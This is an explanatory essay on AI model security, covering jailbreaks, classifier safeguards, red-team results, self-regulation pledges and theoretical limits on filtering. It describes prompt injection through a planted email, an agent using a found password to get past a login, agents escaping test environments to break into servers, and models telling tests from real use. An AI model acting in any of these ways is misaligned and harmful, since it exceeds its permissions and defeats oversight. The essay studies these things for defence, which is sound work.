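# Securing large AI models: technical breakthroughs or self-regulation by AI companies?

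## What is a secure large model, and who proposes what?

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is secure to the extent that it withstands people who try to misuse, hijack or steal it, and reliably stays within the limits its makers set. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed voluntary commitments on model security at the White House, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' computers. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Others wanted a law, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked an AI safety bill in the Senate the same day, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).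 Talks on a bipartisan bill had already stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

### Models, weights and safeguards

A large model is a general-purpose AI model trained on very large amounts of data. "General-purpose" means that it can do many kinds of task, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. The most capable large models are called frontier models.

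Training produces a very long list of numbers called the model weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone who has them can run it on their own machines and remove the protections that the developer added. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

A safeguard is any technical measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking forbidden actions. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to decline certain requests. They add others around the model, such as a classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the exchange and blocks what it flags as dangerous.

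### Security and safety

People use "safety" for almost anything that could go wrong with AI, from bad medical advice to human extinction, while "security" is usually narrower. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate harm.

In their illustration, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes the number, and if it doesn't match, he knows noise has garbled something. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum for her altered text. Detecting her changes requires a code that depends on a secret key only Alice and Bob hold. An attacker, unlike noise, adapts to the defence, so a model that behaves well with a million ordinary users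 may still fail with the first person who sets out to break it.

The terms "safety" and "security" have no settled usage. Bengio and colleagues include malicious use among the risks in their *safety* report. The pledges that seven companies made at the White House in 2023, published in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, put testing for misuse under "safety" and the protection of model weights under "security". The two also depend on each other, since an attacker who takes over a self-driving car can cause a crash. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) treats security as often a precondition of safety.

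Drawing the line at intent leaves one awkward case. Suppose a company's own agent leaves its test environment and enters a stranger's servers without being told to. Under Lin and colleagues' definition, this is a safety failure because no human attacker is involved, but the owner of the servers would call it a break-in. The barriers that should have prevented it, such as network isolation and access rights, are also ordinary security measures, so it seems reasonable to count containment as part of security. The signatories of the September 2026 accord promised containment too, agreeing that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

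### Four things to secure

On this wider understanding a company has four things to secure, and it can do well on one of them and badly on another.

A secure large model has to resist misuse by its own users. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to write a text message that looks as if it came from a bank, intending to send it to pensioners. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content as well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common they are. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests.

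It also has to secure the model against third parties who hijack it to harm the user. For example, a woman asks her AI assistant to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to forward her bank statements to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material that a model reads in order to turn it against its user. The potential harm grows with what the model can do. An assistant that only writes summaries might produce a misleading one, whereas an assistant with access to email and payments might send the user's money to the attacker.

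Then there are the weights, which the company has to secure against theft. The everyday comparison is an employee who leaves for a rival with the secret recipe on a memory stick. Stolen weights are worse than a stolen recipe in one respect, because the thief can remove the safeguards, and after that no account ban or software update reaches the copy. The companies that signed in 2023 promised to limit access to staff whose jobs require it and to run programmes for detecting insiders who might leak. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, note that senior US officials had also warned of theft by states such as China. (With an open-weight model there is nothing left to steal, and the argument moves to whether the developer should have published it.)

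Finally, the company has to protect the outside world from its own systems. For example, an office manager might leave a software agent to renew some licences overnight. The agent reaches a login page it has no right to pass, finds a colleague's password in an old file, and uses it to continue. It has then broken into someone's account, although nobody intended an attack. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was of the same kind but on a far larger scale.

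Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They say an auditor of an AI company should examine intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, and information security, including theft of a model or user data. They add harms such as addiction to AI, which matter but are hard to call security problems.

For all four, the answer to "is it secure?" depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and money they have. Lin and colleagues break a security problem into an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. Safeguards that stop a bored teenager may not stop a paid team with three months to work, and a server that keeps out criminals may not keep out a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one of the engineers. A company that calls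 its model secure without saying against whom tells its customers very little. Containment has the most unusual threat model, since the "adversary" is the company's own model, which already runs on the company's systems.

### The pledges so far

Self-regulation means rules that companies set for themselves, alone or together, with no legal penalty for breaking them. In AI it has mostly taken the form of voluntary commitments, public promises to follow a practice that the law does not require. Many companies have also published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and when the company would stop. The main dates are these:

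- **21 July 2023.** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make eight commitments at the White House. Fifteen companies have signed by the end of the year, and Apple joins on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).
- **May 2024.** At an international AI summit in Seoul, developers pledge to publish safety frameworks.
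- **2025.** Twelve companies publish or update such frameworks, by Bengio and colleagues' count.
- **2 June 2026.** President Trump signs an order under which the government may vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees, as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). The administration reportedly completes the framework in August without publishing it, according to the Center for American Progress.
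- **29 September 2026.** Six companies sign the White House accord, which provides for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board.
- **3 December 2026.** The signatories agree with the White House to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, as set out in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

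### Who proposes what

One view is that better technology can make models secure, much as a secret key secures a message. Alice's key protects her message whatever Eve intends, and nobody has to trust the telephone company. If AI had something comparable, the character of the people who run AI companies would matter much less.

Few people hold this view without qualification. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, came close on the day of the signing, when he saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes him as saying that "we're also creating technologies to advance the safety of AI". Shri Narayanan, a professor of engineering at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that innovation goes into the safety and security of models as well as their capabilities. Neither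 man claimed that technology would be enough by itself, and Huang had just signed a voluntary accord.

Supporters of self-regulation argue that the companies understand their systems best and that the systems change faster than legislatures can write rules. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters, adding that they are very complex. David Sacks, his adviser on AI until early 2026, called the accord Trump signed with industry leaders "far better than waiting years for some international agreement" in a post quoted by Sanger (2026). The accord starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

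The most careful case for self-regulation is the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026). The Institute argues that rules written in advance tend to be too prescriptive, whereas a company that has to show an expert auditor that its controls are sound can change them as the technology changes. It adds that because the commitment is public, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company for breaking it, so self-regulation would be partly enforceable. However, the Institute acknowledges that the commitment does not cover new developers that have not signed it.

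A mixed group holds that neither technology nor promises will be enough unless outsiders can verify and enforce them. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They say that financial statements and food supply chains get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does, and they think third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". Publishing more information would not solve this, in their view, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. So they propose independent auditors with deep access to non-public information.

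Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said in a May 2026 statement that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, *White House working group on AI*, 2026). Ben Buchanan, who helped to write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew at the time that pledges alone would not be enough. The view also has support within the industry, where OpenAI backs a bill that would require outside reviews of AI models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

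Brundage and colleagues would build a profession of private auditors, partly to avoid relying entirely on the government's expertise. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that Congress has an obligation to legislate, and Nat Purser's institute, which also employs Brundage, supports mandatory audits for every frontier developer.

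The September accord also includes auditors, but these people differ from the supporters of self-regulation on who picks the auditor, how much the auditor gets to see, and what happens to a company after a bad finding.

### Why technology and self-regulation are not alternatives

A safeguard protects people only after a company has paid for it and switched it on. For example, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to internal tests it had run with reduced safeguards, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards mistook the real attack commands in the evidence for an attack and blocked the requests, so the staff finished the job with a model on their own machines. Safeguards existed in both cases, but the results depended on where companies had chosen to apply them.

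Strict safeguards turn away some legitimate customers, as they did here, and caution can delay a product. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems at OpenAI, spoke of "a trade-off" when the company stopped work on a new model in September. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, found that their strength varies substantially from one company to another. Some of that variation may reflect skill. But companies can read much of the same published research, so I expect some of it also reflects how much each one was willing to give up for stronger safeguards.

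A promise is empty without a working safeguard. The companies that signed commitments in 2023 agreed to red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses before others do. In the same text, they called this "an open area of scientific inquiry" and accepted that weaknesses may remain even after robust testing. So a company could do everything it had promised and still release a model that a determined user can break. The tests have since become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

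Outside verification also needs technical progress. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, with higher levels relying less on the company's word. At the top level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, and recommend that the leading developers aim for the second level in the near term.

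## How hard is it to misuse today's best-protected models?

Specialists can still get dangerous help from the best-protected models, but it takes them hours or days of work, and a novice would probably need far longer. One rival model, Grok 4.5, can be broken with attacks that cost about $58 to find. The protection covers only a few subjects, mainly weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, so a model that resists misuse on those may be easy to trick on others.

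### How the layers work

Companies protect these models in layers. The first, refusal training, teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, but it is fairly easy to get around on its own. In The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, Matt Fredrikson, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who also runs the security company Gray Swan, says that determined people can bypass guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort".

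The second layer is the classifier, which may read the user's request, the model's answer or both. Because it is a separate system with a single job, a prompt that gets past the model's training may not work on the classifier. The company can also replace a classifier without retraining the model.

The third layer is account monitoring. The company searches past conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. One question about how a water plant controls its pumps is harmless, but forty such questions from one account, mixed with refused requests about malware, might lead the company to close the account. Monitoring comes too late to stop the first answers, but it makes trial and error riskier for the attacker.

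*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares layers of this kind to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an attack gets through only where the holes line up. Suppose each of three layers misses one attack in ten. If the misses are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if every layer misses the same attacks, one in ten still gets through, and the second and third layers add nothing. So a company gains most from layers that fail in different ways.

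A classifier scores each exchange, and the company chooses the score at which an exchange is blocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model.

In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block requests with little defensive value, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as breaking into a client's network at the client's request, because Anthropic can't yet tell the professionals from the criminals. The classifiers block much lower-risk work too, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, because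 it falls partly inside the margin. Ordinary debugging and patching should pass. If the classifiers block a programmer's request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The margin blocks some harmless requests that are close to harmful ones, so an attacker who only just gets past the safeguards reaches only harmless requests. Anthropic said in June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was of this minor kind.

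Stronger safeguards can also affect harmless users. After Amazon researchers reported one way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government restricted the model for some weeks, and Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that under 5% of traffic went to the weaker model at launch. That upper limit is equivalent to 50,000 requests per million.

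Even a classifier with a wide margin guards against misuse only in the subjects it covers. Fable 5's cyber classifiers don't cover the fake bank message to pensioners, because Anthropic treats fraud without malware as a separate matter.

### Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how its classifiers work. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help purify restricted chemicals. They then used a model without refusal training to write many example requests and answers for each category. They translated and rephrased these examples, added known jailbreak styles, and trained two classifiers on the results and a pool of ordinary harmless requests.

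One classifier read the user's request, and the other read the model's answer as it was produced and could cut the answer off mid-sentence. If a new danger appeared, the company could add it to the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

To test the design, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent about 4,700 hours on it by the central estimate, and more than 3,000 by a cautious one. Nobody obtained all ten answers at even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One person's apparent success was due to a bug in the surrounding software, which briefly went on releasing text after the classifier had flagged it.

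The prototype achieved this partly by refusing far more requests than later versions did. The researchers then built a more practical version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests, the protected model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, against 14% without the classifiers. These are good results, but only the prototype faced the 3,000 hours of human attack, so the paper doesn't show that one system can both withstand such an attack and refuse so few extra requests.

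Later testing found attacks that got past the pair of classifiers, partly because neither had access to the whole exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request, since an answer like "yes, the second one" is unclear without the question. This worked better but needed 50% more computing.

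To cut costs, they put a cheaper classifier in front, which read everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to the stronger one. The cheaper classifier could flag many harmless exchanges without causing refusals, because it only passed them on for a second check.

In the final version, an even cheaper device called a probe does the first check. As a model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a number it has learned, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

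p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of learned numbers, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. The model has to compute x anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the stronger classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. The combination helps because the two make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers.

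Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Out of every million requests, the probe forwarded about 55,000 and the system marked 500 for refusal. The table compares the system with earlier designs. A "high-risk break" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

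| System | High-risk breaks | Refusals per million requests | Computing (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 730 | 100 |
| One classifier on the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 380 | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then strong one | 5 in 569,000 | 360 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then strong classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 500 | 3.5 |

The gains are real but smaller than the paper's headline comparisons suggest. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, which would be a fall from 3,800 refusals per million to 500. But when they ran the older design for comparison, it refused only 730 per million. They also measure their 40-fold saving in computing against the compute-heavy single classifier. Compared with the older pair of classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold, which is still very large.

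The 500 refusals include any requests that deserved refusal, so at most 500 harmless requests in a million are turned away. These refusals affect some users more than others. A biologist may run into the classifier every week, while a novelist may never see it. The researchers also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

There is less evidence on the final system's strength than on its cost. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk break. At the older pair's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. That was also true of the previous version, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found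 universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system may well be stronger, but the bounty hunters' failure doesn't show that such experts would fail too.

Even attackers who get past a model's safeguards may get worse answers from it. Two of the attacks on the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The researchers expect that attackers could find methods that reduce performance less.

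### Measuring a break

If experts can eventually break almost any model, knowing that a model can be broken isn't very informative. Testers therefore measure the effort required, such as the hours an expert needs, the dollars spent on an automated search, or the share of attempts that succeed. These measures don't show how much effort a particular criminal would need, since he could use a jailbreak that someone else has posted online. They are most useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

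How much a jailbreak unlocks also matters. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. This distinction led to a dispute almost as soon as Fable 5 came out, when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Without an agreed scale, outsiders had no good way to judge who was right.

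In June 2026 Anthropic proposed judging the severity of a jailbreak by four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks the same technique unlocks.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

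In Anthropic's draft, the scores on the four criteria add up to a level from 0 to 4. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it, and a jailbreak with no capability gain gets 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021 if, as Anthropic assumes, no other tool could find the flaw then. The same behaviour scores 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

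This makes some sense, because a criminal gains nothing from tricking a model into giving him information he could get from a free tool. But "existing tools" include other AI models, so if a rival releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, a jailbreak of the well-protected model receives a lower severity score. The score can fall while the public's overall exposure rises, because it measures only the extra harm from one jailbreak.

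The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since published a similar scale for use across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the scale uses four criteria that closely match the earlier ones, each scored from 0 to 3, and that capability gain again limits the overall rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

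### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. On the second, experts had to invent a new one, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long.

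The time needed rose 40-fold, from ten minutes to seven hours, but seven hours is still only a working day. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the forbidden answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. It thinks a novice would take far longer than its experts. The 40-fold rise comes from only two models and one subject, biology, which is among the most heavily defended. Requests outside biology were often much easier to get answered on the same model, and basic, publicly available jailbreaks worked on some systems released at about the same time.

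FAR.AI's leaderboard compares companies more directly, because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models in July 2026. It broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, most of them from public sources, which can combine into more than 100 million attacks. It then tested each model against 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by experts. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

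| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

About one in 16 random attacks and about three quarters of expert-built attacks got past Grok 4.5's safeguards across at least one whole area. For cyberattacks alone, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak on Grok fell to $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary.

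The figure for the two strongest models is a statistical minimum. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, working attacks are rare but may still exist, and FAR.AI calculated the least someone would probably have to spend to find one. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives this minimum as $14,200, about 245 times the cost for Grok and 51 times the cost for Gemini.

Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He is right that the leaderboard measures breadth and cost, not how much an attacker would gain from the answers. AISI similarly warns about its own results that a model may comply with a harmful request and still give a wrong answer. However, Shah's objection doesn't explain why the same attacks failed completely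 against two competitors. Some of the 249 jailbreaks found in Gemini may be unimportant, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

FAR.AI's results have a more important limit, which applies to all four models. The researchers left out attacks that search for a weakness by watching how the target responds. These are one kind of adaptive attack, that is, attacks that are designed against a particular defence. A fixed test runs the same attacks on every model.

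Scale AI's *Fortress* is an example of a fixed test. Experts wrote about 1,010 harmful prompts and paired each one with a harmless prompt on a related subject, so the test can catch a model that scores well simply by refusing everything. Tests like this are cheap to run and repeatable, and they show which models lack basic protection, but real attackers go on to try prompts that aren't in the test.

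Models can be much less resistant to adaptive attacks than to direct jailbreaks. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models from 0 to 100 on their resistance to two sets of direct jailbreaks and one adaptive attack. Gemini 3 scored 95 and Grok 4 scored 97 on one of the direct sets, but they scored 20 and 23 against the adaptive attack. GPT-5 fell from 99 to 75, while Claude 4.5 fell only from almost 100 to 96.

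Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored highest, at 98 or above. But their weights are public, and AISI found that removing the refusal training from such a model is cheap. An attacker who does that doesn't need a jailbreak, so the high scores are weak evidence of how hard these models are to misuse.

Cisco found a similar gap when it tested 15 closed models, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker could keep trying. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, from a few per cent to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, and from a few per cent to between 11% and 16% against Anthropic's models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly poorly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8%, so a buyer who compared only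 single-prompt scores could easily choose the wrong model.

Adaptive attacks have also beaten defences that had looked strong. In October 2025, researchers reported that such attacks had defeated twelve published defences. In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack had broken the strongest classifiers then deployed.

The newest results come from Gray Swan, Fredrikson's company, which launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December 2026. The tracker's results show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Two of Google's newest models did best against prompt injection. Attackers took over Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attempts in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. These tests covered different models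 and a different kind of attack from FAR.AI's, so they don't offset Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor results in July, but they suggest that a company can defend well against one threat and poorly against another.

### Why some models are so much harder to break

Engineering has made a large difference. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, has worked on attacks against AI for a decade and was pessimistic about defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. In its summary, FAR.AI now concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." It argues that companies with weaker protections could fix every weakness it found, because other companies already defend against the same types of attack.

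This seems right for the attacks FAR.AI ran. AISI similarly concluded from its own testing that differences in how well systems resist attack usually reflect how much effort a company has put into its defences and which models it chooses to protect with them. When AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

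Some of these choices are visible from outside. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for biology using expert-built attacks fell from ten to none, while the other areas did not improve overall. Cisco found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, which is off by default, roughly halved the success rate of attacks in conversation. These examples don't show how much each company spent, but the cost of computing is becoming a poor excuse for weak safeguards, since Anthropic's latest classifiers need only 3.5% of the computing power its older ones did.

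On this evidence, a company can choose whether breaking its model takes $58 or a team of experts, but it can't choose to be secure against everyone. FAR.AI's slogan goes too far if it means otherwise. The models that held in July were tested against a fixed set of attacks, and more determined attackers have broken the best classifiers.

That choice affects people who never use the company's products, because an attacker who fails with one model can try another. The number of alternatives will probably grow, since the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly. AISI therefore expects strong safeguards on the leading models to delay misuse rather than prevent it. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the same abilities to prepare before those abilities become cheap and widely available.

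## Could a technical breakthrough guarantee security?

Technology can already guarantee security against some attacks on AI systems, within stated limits, but probably can't do so against all of them. For example, a developer can build an email assistant so that incoming emails can't change its plan of action, but the assistant will be able to do less. Nobody has a comparable method for stopping users from misusing a model, and several theoretical results suggest that such a method may not exist for current types of models.

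### What a guarantee would mean

The safeguards that developers use today make an attack take more effort, but encryption offers stronger protection. A key of 128 ones and zeros has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. If the sender is worried about faster machines, adding one more digit to the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the sender's.

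Encryption is secure only under certain conditions. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper has no method much faster than trying the keys, and they have good evidence for this but no proof. The key also has to stay secret, so encryption doesn't protect someone who reads theirs out over the phone. A security guarantee therefore always takes the form "if these assumptions hold, this class of attack fails". Anyone who claims one for AI has to state its assumptions and the attacks it covers.

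A low failure rate doesn't guarantee security, because attackers can try again. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight models to check each action against the user's request. Across six kinds of adaptive attack, prompt injections succeeded in an average of 2.92% of cases on one model and 3.75% on the other. Those rates are very good by the standards of the field, but if each malicious email had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have about a 95% chance that at least one worked.

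### Can anyone prove that a model will always refuse?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal training can't give a guarantee unless it removes a behaviour completely. They treat a model as a mixture of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the model's probability distribution over sentences, P₋ is an ill-behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed anything. Training lowers α. A prompt then shifts the weights again, because a model's next sentence depends on the text before it. Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost like its ill-behaved part. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

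(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Here β measures how different the two parts are, and ε is how far short of full misbehaviour the attacker will accept. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making a behaviour much rarer adds little to the length. In experiments with Llama 2 models, the researchers estimated log 1/α at between 18 and 30, or a starting weight between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Moving from the first weight to the second makes the behaviour about 160,000 times rarer, but with their lowest value for β, which is 5, the attacker needs only 12/5, or 2.4, more sentences.

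These estimates are rough. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so the researchers used separately trained models as stand-ins. They also tested behaviours such as disagreeableness, and getting a model to sound disagreeable is much easier than getting it to give correct instructions for a weapon. The theorem covers a model with no classifier monitoring it and no limit on prompt length. Wolf and colleagues accept that better training forces attackers to write longer prompts, so a length limit could in theory protect a well-trained model. The theorem would not apply if training removed a behaviour altogether, although it is hard to see how a developer could confirm that the behaviour's probability is exactly zero.

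Could a filter around the model provide the guarantee instead? Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give three reasons to doubt it.

The researchers start from Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless the property is trivial. So no filter can correctly sort all the programs a model might write into harmful and harmless. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. A filter can also block every program it can't classify, but it would then deny users some harmless programs.

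Another argument is that a model can disguise a harmful answer by putting it into a code that the user can read. A filter that checks only the coded answer can't determine what the user is able to decode, so filtering with certainty would mean allowing everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model follows coding instructions perfectly and that the filter checks only the answer. It therefore doesn't apply to Anthropic's newer classifiers, which also check the request and the model's internal activations, though that doesn't make them reliable.

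The argument with the most practical importance is that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. Each answer is harmless and rightly passes the filter, so better judgement of single answers doesn't help. However, the user has to know which pieces he needs and how they fit together, which may be the hardest part. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat misuse as a security problem and rely more on restricting access and monitoring users, as they would with any other system that they can't make perfect.

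Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography itself to show a limit on filters. A company wants a filter that costs much less to run than the model it protects. A filter as powerful as the model would be expensive, and the company would then have to worry about whether the filter was trustworthy. Ball and colleagues build their proof on this difference in computing power, using a time-lock puzzle, which is a sealed message that is quick to write but takes a fixed amount of computing to open. In the classic version, whoever opens it has to compute

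r^(2^t) mod n

Opening the puzzle means squaring the number r, t times in a row, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. There is no known shortcut for anyone who doesn't know the two prime numbers that multiply to n. The puzzle's writer chose those primes, so they can seal it quickly. If t is large enough, the model has time to open the puzzle and the filter doesn't. The researchers prove that for some models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They prove a similar result for filters that check answers, even those that run longer than the model.

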